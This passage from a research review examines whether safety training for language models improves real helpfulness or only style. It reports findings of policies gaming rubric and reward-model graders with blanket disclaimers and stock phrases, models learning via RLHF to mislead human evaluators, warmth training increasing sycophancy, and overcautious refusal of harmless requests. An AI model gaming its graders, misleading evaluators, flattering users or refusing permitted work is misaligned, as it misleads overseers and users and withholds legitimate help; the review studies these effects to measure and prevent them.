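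Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for containing something. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. Listing facts that should appear is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. The evidence is correlational, and each policy was trained only once. But the concern applies directly to safety, because a policy can satisfy a criterion that asks for a warning by adding the same disclaimer to every response.

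Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw a similar pattern on medical questions. The training grader's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The team's remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. All responses to the same prompt face the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. The results below are the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model:

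| Questions and method | Best score during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline much more than it raised the peak. A developer who stopped the ordinary science run at its best point would have a better model than one who used dropout and kept going. But finding that point takes the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per token. Dropout also poses a safety risk that these experiments didn't test. If only one criterion forbids dangerous content, a dangerous response isn't penalized at any step where that criterion is dropped, so a developer should probably keep such criteria in place throughout.

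Others work on the rubric or the grader. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training, on the grounds that fixes applied during training leave them in place. The rubric can also be updated as the policy changes, but Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops and drifting criteria. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a grader so that they could identify when a policy began to exploit them. They also explored whether an AI agent could detect that moment from the training logs.

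### Can safety and helpfulness both improve?

Training may trade safety for helpfulness, or the reverse, even when nobody has fooled the graders. Plaut (2026) studied this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, where agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The benchmark, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly. For example, a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to delete as many files as possible, and the agent should realise that some of them are important.

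Plaut collected attempts at these tasks from 27 models and had two language models score each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut then trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse attempts without a separate reward model. Some models trained on the safety scores, some on the helpfulness scores, some on one and then the other, and some on the average of the two. Plaut evaluated each trained model with the grader that hadn't supplied its training scores, so a model couldn't do well just by learning one grader's quirks.

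Across all these versions, safer agents were less helpful. A straight line fit the two scores with R² = 0.77, and training on both scores at once only produced another point near that line. However, about 84% of the gains from safety training remained after later training on helpfulness.

Training failed to improve both scores even though good examples were available. To enter the combined training set, the better attempt had to beat the other by at least 2 points on the average of the two scores. Its leads on the two scores therefore added up to at least 4 points, and neither lead could exceed 3, so it was ahead by at least 1 point on both. The two scores were also almost uncorrelated across the attempts in the training data, so they didn't conflict in general. An agent could usually score well on both by gathering information and then offering the user clear options, but the models didn't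 learn to do this from training.

OpenAI's safe-completion experiment, by contrast, found that people rated the new model much more helpful and slightly safer than its refusal-trained twin. Several differences could explain this:

| | Plaut's agents | OpenAI's safe-completion model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Actions the model takes | Content the model writes |
| Starting point or comparison | Models that act at the first opportunity | A model trained to comply or refuse |
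| What counts as helpful | Completing the task | Completing the task or helping in another way |
| Source of training responses | Mostly attempts by other models | The policy's own responses during reinforcement learning |
| Reward for both qualities | Preference for the higher average | Product of the two scores |

The comparison model probably matters a lot. Replacing a flat refusal with safe advice makes a chatbot more helpful at little risk, but an agent that rushes ahead has to slow down to become safer. The definition of helpfulness matters too, because an agent that stops to ask a question hasn't yet completed the task. No experiment has tested these factors separately. Plaut's result therefore shows that one common training method can fail to improve safety and helpfulness together, but it doesn't show that agents can't improve on both.

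### Warning signs and the price of each remedy

The clearest warning sign is a training score that keeps rising after an independent grader's score has levelled off. A developer who can't run a second grader throughout training can look for signs that are easier to check. The policy may score above almost everything in the reward model's training data, as Anthropic's did on harmlessness. It may also use stock phrases, write longer responses, or refuse more harmless prompts. Yang and colleagues saw responses collapse into similar templates late in training when they didn't use dropout.

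Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no outside grader. They give the policy the rubric, have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and compare how probable those responses are under the policy with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the policy already behaves without the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' score. With the weaker grader, the training score did not show this peak and kept rising almost to the end of training.

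Each remedy has its own cost:

| Remedy | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Stopping early, or a larger KL penalty | Any real improvement still to come |
| A larger reward model | More computation for every response scored |
| More helpfulness prompts | A smaller share of training on harmful requests |
| Fresh comparisons from the newest policy | New labels every round, for shrinking gains |
| A stronger rubric grader | A much higher price per response, with gaps in the rubric left open |
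| Dropping criteria at random | Almost no computation, but some steps without a needed rule |

Another option is to remove a score that the policy might exploit. In DuoAlign, Wang and colleagues gave every safe response to a harmful prompt the same reward. They trained three models this way and tested them with and without visible reasoning. On a hard set of harmful prompts, the share handled safely in both modes rose by 24 to 32 percentage points, but the share of suspicious-looking harmless prompts answered in both modes fell by 5 to 8 points. The language model that graded these tests was different from the one used as the judge in training.

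That fall can't be attributed to the flat reward alone, because the method also changed other parts of training. A more direct effect of the flat reward would be less useful replies to harmful prompts, but the main tests didn't measure this. They recorded only whether a response was unsafe or a refusal. OpenAI instead graded safe responses for helpfulness, which rewards the policy for offering more than a refusal but also gives it another score to exploit. This makes sense for a developer who can check the helpfulness grader against human judgments, as OpenAI did, but the flat reward is safer with a cheap judge that nobody has checked.

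## Whether more natural responses are more helpful ones

After safety training, developers sometimes report that a model is more pleasant or more natural to talk to as well as safer. That could mean at least four things. Take the user whose Python program has frozen:

| What improved | How to measure it | A reply that scores well here but may fail elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | How predictable the wording is, or people's ratings of grammar and coherence | "Programs can stop in a number of different ways." |
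| Pleasant tone | Ratings of warmth, politeness or engagement | "Frozen programs are so annoying! I'm sure you'll sort it out." |
| Perceived helpfulness | The user's rating straight after reading | Confident, tidy steps for the wrong operating system |
| Task done | Whether the program stopped | The right command and not a word more |

*Naturalness* is how fluent, conversational and unforced a response sounds. A more natural response may also be more helpful, but that needs separate evidence.

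### How studies have measured naturalness

Few safety studies report naturalness by name. Most that report something similar measure engagement or fluency, and several of these studied chatbots that predate ChatGPT-style assistants.

*SaFeRDialogues* (2021) describes training chatbots to respond gracefully when a user objects to something offensive the chatbot has written. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses for engagingness and civility, and compared whole conversations to check that the training hadn't damaged ordinary chat. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023) reports similar comparisons for a model that received examples of safe replies but no extra training. People generally found its replies more prosocial, engaging and coherent than those of the alternatives.

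*Learn What NOT to Learn* (2023) measures fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each next word. Canned refusals are very predictable, so a chatbot that declined every request could score as very fluent. The study also had people rate fluency and engagingness, but it defined an engaging response as one that can keep the user in a long conversation, even though someone who needs help with a frozen program wants a short one.

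*SafeAligner* (2024) introduces a method for steering a model's output during generation and uses GPT-4 to rate responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and, separately, on engagement. An engagement score of 5 meant a human-like tone, and a 1 meant a robotic or boring one. Engagement in this sense is close to naturalness, but GPT-4 gave both ratings at the same time, so a response's tone may have influenced its helpfulness rating.

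*Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (2024) studied preference training that wasn't aimed at safety. GPT-4 compared the bots before and after training, with separate ratings for naturalness and adherence. The trained bots had a win-rate advantage of about 15% on naturalness but only 5% on adherence.

The closest recent case is OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announces a ChatGPT model with fewer unnecessary refusals, fewer moralising preambles and a more "natural conversational style". OpenAI illustrates the style with paired replies and gives no score for it. The pairs mix changes of tone with changes of substance:

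- Asked why they can't find love in San Francisco, the user used to get "you're not broken" as an opening. The new reply drops that line, but its first sentence still says that the cause usually isn't something wrong with the person.
- Asked about the biggest baseball signing of the off-season, the old model named one from the year before. The new model named the right one, which is a gain in accuracy and has little to do with tone.
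- Asked for help with a long-distance archery calculation, the old model began with what it wouldn't do and then gave the physics, including the equations for air resistance. The new model started helping at once and worked out a range for a typical arrow, but gave less of the physics.

OpenAI measured accuracy separately. On questions in fields such as medicine and law, the new model's hallucination rate was 26.8% lower than its predecessors' when it could search the web. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a score of 54.1% on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, slightly below GPT-5.2 Instant's 55.4%. The new model also did worse on average on difficult prompts that invite disallowed content, including sexual content and self-harm, though OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses when it tried the model with real users. A model that sounds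 more natural can evidently improve on some measures of substance and get worse on others.

### Sounding better without helping more

A policy can become more pleasant by refusing more politely. In an example from *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a bomb recipe. Before training, the model apologised and declined to help. After training, it also cited a violation of guidelines and offered help with "safety or other topics". Both replies are safe and the second is a little more courteous, but it would be just as useless to someone whose harmless question the model had mistaken for a harmful one.

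Cutting stock phrases has a similar effect. If a model gives the same correct answer without first telling the user to take a breath, the user saves a few seconds and some irritation, but the answer itself is no better.

The grader can also create the appearance of progress. If training has moved the policy towards a style that the grader scores highly, anyone who evaluates the policy with a similar grader will record the change as extra helpfulness.

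### When the better-sounding answer contains more

Sometimes the same change brings both. *Refuse without Refusal* describes an experiment with four language models, each fine-tuned on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. Only the safety responses differed between versions. Some had a stock refusal followed by a reason, some had the refusal alone, and some had the reason alone. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

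| Safety responses used in training | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered, AdvBench | Harmful requests answered, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |

When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on stock refusals and reasons declined, while the model trained on reasons alone gave the steps. Softer wording alone couldn't have counted as a success, because the judge treated partial refusals and overcautious replies as failures. Its verdicts also agreed closely with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81). The loss in safety was small. With training on reasons alone, compliance rose by 4 percentage points on one set of harmful requests, and it averaged 20% across four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, against 21% for the model also trained on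 stock refusals.

The proposed explanation is that the model learns to associate a fixed opening such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" with alarming words, while giving a reason makes it attend to what the user is asking. Consistent with this, the model answered 80% of harmless questions when the reasons named the specific problem, such as counterfeiting money, and 66% when they referred vaguely to "this kind of behavior".

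A refusal can also contain useful information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* includes GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics request that o3 answered in full. GPT-5 withheld the numbers but named the relevant fire-safety standards, recommended certified firing systems and listed what to look for in the manufacturer's data. A licensed display operator could act on that advice. Deleting the pleasantries from any improved refusal is a quick way to check whether the rest is usable.

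### Marking with the training grader

If a developer trains a policy against a reward model and then uses the same reward model to measure the policy's improvement, the measured gain includes everything the reward model overrates. In the simple case from the previous section, where true quality and the grader's error vary equally, half of the gain is error. Testing on new prompts doesn't help, because the reward model applies the same preferences to them.

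Li and colleagues evaluated their models this way. Their reward was the average of four scores from one small scoring model: politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 on about 6,000 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, then had the same scoring model rate responses to another 1,000. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the scores changed as follows:

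| Quality | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Meaningfulness | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Actionability | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Safety | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Politeness accounts for a quarter of the total gain. Li and colleagues take the higher actionability score as a sign that the models didn't start refusing valid requests, but a test of adversarial prompts can't show that.

One of the paper's examples raises doubts about the substance of the trained model's replies. A user playing a secret agent asks how someone might get past facial recognition. The original model outlines some published attack methods and the defences against them. The trained model declines and remarks on the importance of understanding biometric security. Its reply is safer but contains almost no information.

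In the one independent check, three people compared the 7-billion-parameter model's responses before and after training on 100 test prompts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's response in 72% of cases and the original's in 10%. That is decent evidence that people like the new responses better. The comparison recorded only an overall preference, so it is unclear whether they liked the safety, the manners or the content.

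*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) has no such check. Pant trained OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on HH-RLHF in three ways: by imitating the preferred responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), by direct preference optimisation (DPO), and by SFT followed by DPO. DPO needs no separate reward model, so the evaluation didn't reuse one from training. But the reward model that scored the results had been trained partly on HH-RLHF, so it and the models it scored had learned patterns from the same data.

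Pant used that reward model's single score to judge both harmlessness and helpfulness. For 50 prompts containing "kill", "murder" or "rape", a response counted as harmless if it scored at least −3. For 50 ordinary prompts, a response counted as helpful if it scored above −2.

| Model | Harmless | Average score, harmful prompts | Helpful | Average score, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42% | −3.60 | 22% | −2.89 |
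| SFT | 48% | −3.52 | 56% | −1.32 |
| DPO | 36% | −3.58 | 46% | −2.35 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | −3.68 | 66% | −1.15 |

SFT alone produced more harmless responses than the combined method, which was best on all metrics according to the paper's summary. The combined model also had the lowest average score of the four on harmful prompts, below even the untrained model. With 50 prompts, 48% and 44% are only two responses apart, so the safest reading is that harmlessness barely changed.

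The rise in helpful responses from 11 to 33 out of 50 is too large to be luck. However, Pant mentions that several of the untrained model's responses were irrelevant, incomplete or empty. Going from an empty response to one on the right subject is largely a gain in fluency, and the answer might still be wrong. Pant suggests using human annotators in future work.

A small project can collect some human ratings. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), another study of small models, had experts rate safety and helpfulness on separate five-point scales. Only one expert rated each response, though, so the ratings can't be used to measure how much experts would agree.

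### Averages that leave out unsafe answers

An independent grader can still mislead if the average covers only some of the responses. Suppose a model gives 50 full answers rated 4 for helpfulness and 50 safe refusals rated 1. The average is 2.5. Now 25 of the refusals turn into unsafe answers, and the evaluation leaves out anything unsafe. The average of the remaining 75 is

(50 × 4 + 25 × 1) / 75 = 3.0.

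Helpfulness seems to have risen by half a point, although no safe response got better and a quarter of the responses became unsafe. The filter can also make a clear improvement in safety look like a loss of helpfulness. If the next version turned those 25 unsafe answers back into refusals, its average helpfulness would drop to 2.5.

OpenAI used this filter when it tested safe-completion training, for the sensible reason that a model shouldn't get credit for dangerous help. It also reported safety separately, and safety didn't fall overall.

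The arithmetic puts a limit on how much the filter could have contributed. If a share f of the safe responses, all rated 1, became unsafe and dropped out, an average of m would rise by

f · (m − 1) / (1 − f).

On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale that ends at 4, so the starting score, m, must have been below 3. Even if m had been 3, the filter could have produced that rise only if more than a third of the safe responses had become unsafe. Safety on those prompts stayed about the same, so the filter can't plausibly explain the gain.

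The gains on benign and dual-use prompts were much smaller, so the filter could matter more there. With m at 3, losing 2% of the responses would add about 0.04 points. OpenAI's human comparison avoids the problem, because reviewers could judge either response more helpful whether or not it was safe. They still favoured the safe-completion model by a wide margin.

A developer can also avoid the filter by counting across all prompts. In the invented example, the share of prompts that get a safe response rated 3 or 4 is 50% both before and after the change. Scoring every unsafe response as 0 would lower the average from 2.5 to 2.25, which is at least the right direction.

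### What people's ratings pick up

People seem like the obvious remedy for a biased grader, but they respond to style as well. The user study by Zheng and colleagues is the most detailed evidence on how people perceive different kinds of refusal. It had 480 participants in the United States, who each rated eight responses, for a total of 3,840 ratings. They adopted a benign or malicious motive for each question, then rated the response on several seven-point scales. Adding the reported effects to the baseline gives these averages:

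| Response | Helpful | Transparent | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Redirection to a safer topic | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Refusal with reasons | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Compared with full compliance, a direct refusal lowered perceived helpfulness by 3.68 points, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.42, less than half as much. Partial compliance also had less than half the effect of a direct refusal on frustration and transparency.

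Participants rated the partial answers slightly more transparent about what they disclosed than refusals that openly gave reasons. This is odd because the partial answers were vague by design, and the instructions for writing them ruled out any statement that the response was refusing something or had limits. People can't mark a response down for hiding something if they don't notice that anything is missing.

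The ratings did reflect content to some extent. Partial compliance lowered perceived helpfulness by only 0.76 points relative to full compliance when the motive was benign, but by 2.08 points when it was malicious. This is roughly the difference a developer would want from partial compliance. General information about recovering deleted phone messages may satisfy someone who wants to help a relative, while someone snooping needs the details.

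Participants were less useful as judges of safety. When they rated whether each response was ethically appropriate, the type of response explained about 22% of the variation in their ratings, and the motive explained 0.04%. They mostly considered a response appropriate if it gave them what they had asked for.

Many of the questions were mild, such as how vaccines work or why a balanced diet is healthy. A flat refusal to explain vaccines would annoy almost anyone, so the advantage of partial compliance may be smaller on requests that sound dangerous. Participants were also role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't verify that they stayed in character. Because participants didn't have to carry out tasks such as recovering a message or lighting a fire, the study measured perceived helpfulness and didn't test whether a vague answer was enough to complete the task.

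### Approval without correctness

In some tasks, researchers can check whether approval and correctness rise together. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment on QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long stories. The policy chose one of two answers and argued for it, and a reward model trained on general human preferences scored the result. After training, human evaluators' approval rose by 9.4 points, while correctness fell by 1.8. The evaluators' error rate also rose by 7.4 points.

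In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object that the experiment made correctness almost impossible to learn. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but never the story. The policy received a story cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policies learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

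They then ran the experiment with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and full stories for both policy and reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline must therefore have depended partly on the older model or its prompts.

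This reply seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But it covers only one of the original settings, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Together, the two experiments suggest that this incentive is strongest when the grader can't check the answer. Ordinary users often can't, since they usually ask a chatbot about things they don't already know.

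### Does a warmer tone cost accuracy?

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 combined several changes, so we can't tell from it what a warmer tone does by itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this by training five language models to give warmer responses. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and the problem was worse when users expressed vulnerability. The warm models were also 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs, according to a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026).

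An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), also scored responses selectively, leaving refusals out of the accuracy figures on three of the four tasks. On medical exam questions, the original Llama-8B refused 708 times out of 14,000 and the warm version 56 times. If the original tended to refuse questions it would have got wrong, leaving them out made it look more accurate. But even if the warm version answered all the extra questions incorrectly, that would add less than 5 percentage points to its error rate, so leaving out refusals can't account for most of the reported effect.

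Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) make a more serious objection in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. Any extra training on chat transcripts can damage a model's performance on exam-like tasks, whatever the tone. They therefore trained two versions of each of three models, one on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations with the original wording and the other on the same conversations rewritten to be warm. The table averages their accuracy on three of the tests from the warmth study: trivia, common misconceptions and medical questions.

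| Model | Before training | Original wording | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

Training that left the tone unchanged did about as much damage as training for warmth. Comparing a warm model only with the original model will therefore make damage from the training itself look like an effect of warmth.

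Warmth can still reduce accuracy. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any training, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Instructing it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts avoided the loss. Models trained to match their tone to the subject also did better than uniformly warm models in all six comparisons on a test of whether they stay honest under pressure, although one gap was only 3 points on 125 items.

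The refusal counts in the earlier version of the warmth study are also mixed. On medical questions, training Llama-70B to be warm cut its refusals from 633 to 50, while training it to be cold left them at 710, so tone clearly mattered there. On a disinformation task, refusals fell sharply after both kinds of training.

How much warmth harms responses is therefore uncertain, but the harm seems to be avoidable. A developer can have the model use a friendly tone with a user in distress and still state medical facts plainly.

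### A test protocol

To find out whether safety training made a model more helpful or just made it sound better, a developer can compare responses from before and after the training on a set of prompts. The set should include ordinary requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, ambiguous requests and harmful ones. The developer should choose all the prompts before anyone sees a response and keep every one in the results. For each kind of prompt, the developer should report the share of responses that are safe and useful, safe but useless, and unsafe.

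The automatic grader should not have been used in training. Ideally it comes from a different model family and was trained on different comparisons. It should also be checked against human judgments on a few hundred responses from both models, since it may be accurate on one model's style but not the other's.

Human raters should see the responses in random order without knowing which model wrote them. At least three people should judge each response so the developer can measure agreement. Ideally, one group would rate how natural the responses sound and another how helpful they are, because a rater's liking for the tone can influence both answers.

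To separate style from content, an editor rewrites each model's responses in the other's style without adding or removing information. Raters then judge four versions. These invented averages are on a seven-point scale of helpfulness:

| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's content | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| New model's content | 3.4 | 4.4 |

The score rises from 3.0 to 4.4, a gain of 1.4 points. Changing only the style adds 0.9 points with the old content and 1.0 with the new, an average of 0.95. Changing only the content adds 0.4 points in the old style and 0.5 in the new, an average of 0.45. About two-thirds of the apparent gain in helpfulness therefore comes from style. As in the earlier audit, the editor should also reword the two unswapped versions in their own styles as a control.

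If the developer has the resources to train a third model, Shi and colleagues' control is worth copying. The third model would get the same extra training but keep its original tone, so the developer could tell how much of any change comes from the training rather than the new tone.

Finally, the developer should have people try using the responses. One group gets the old model's answer to the frozen-program question and another gets the new model's, and the developer records how many people in each group stop the program within five minutes. If 60% succeed with the old answer and 70% with the new one, about 350 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the car-theft question, a short quiz could test whether readers now know how to protect a keyless car.

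Harmful requests need a different measure, because a response that helps the user succeed counts as a failure, and no one should test instructions for something like a bomb by following them. Experts in the subject can instead read a plain-text summary of the response, so that a reassuring tone doesn't sway them, and judge how much closer its content would bring someone to causing harm.
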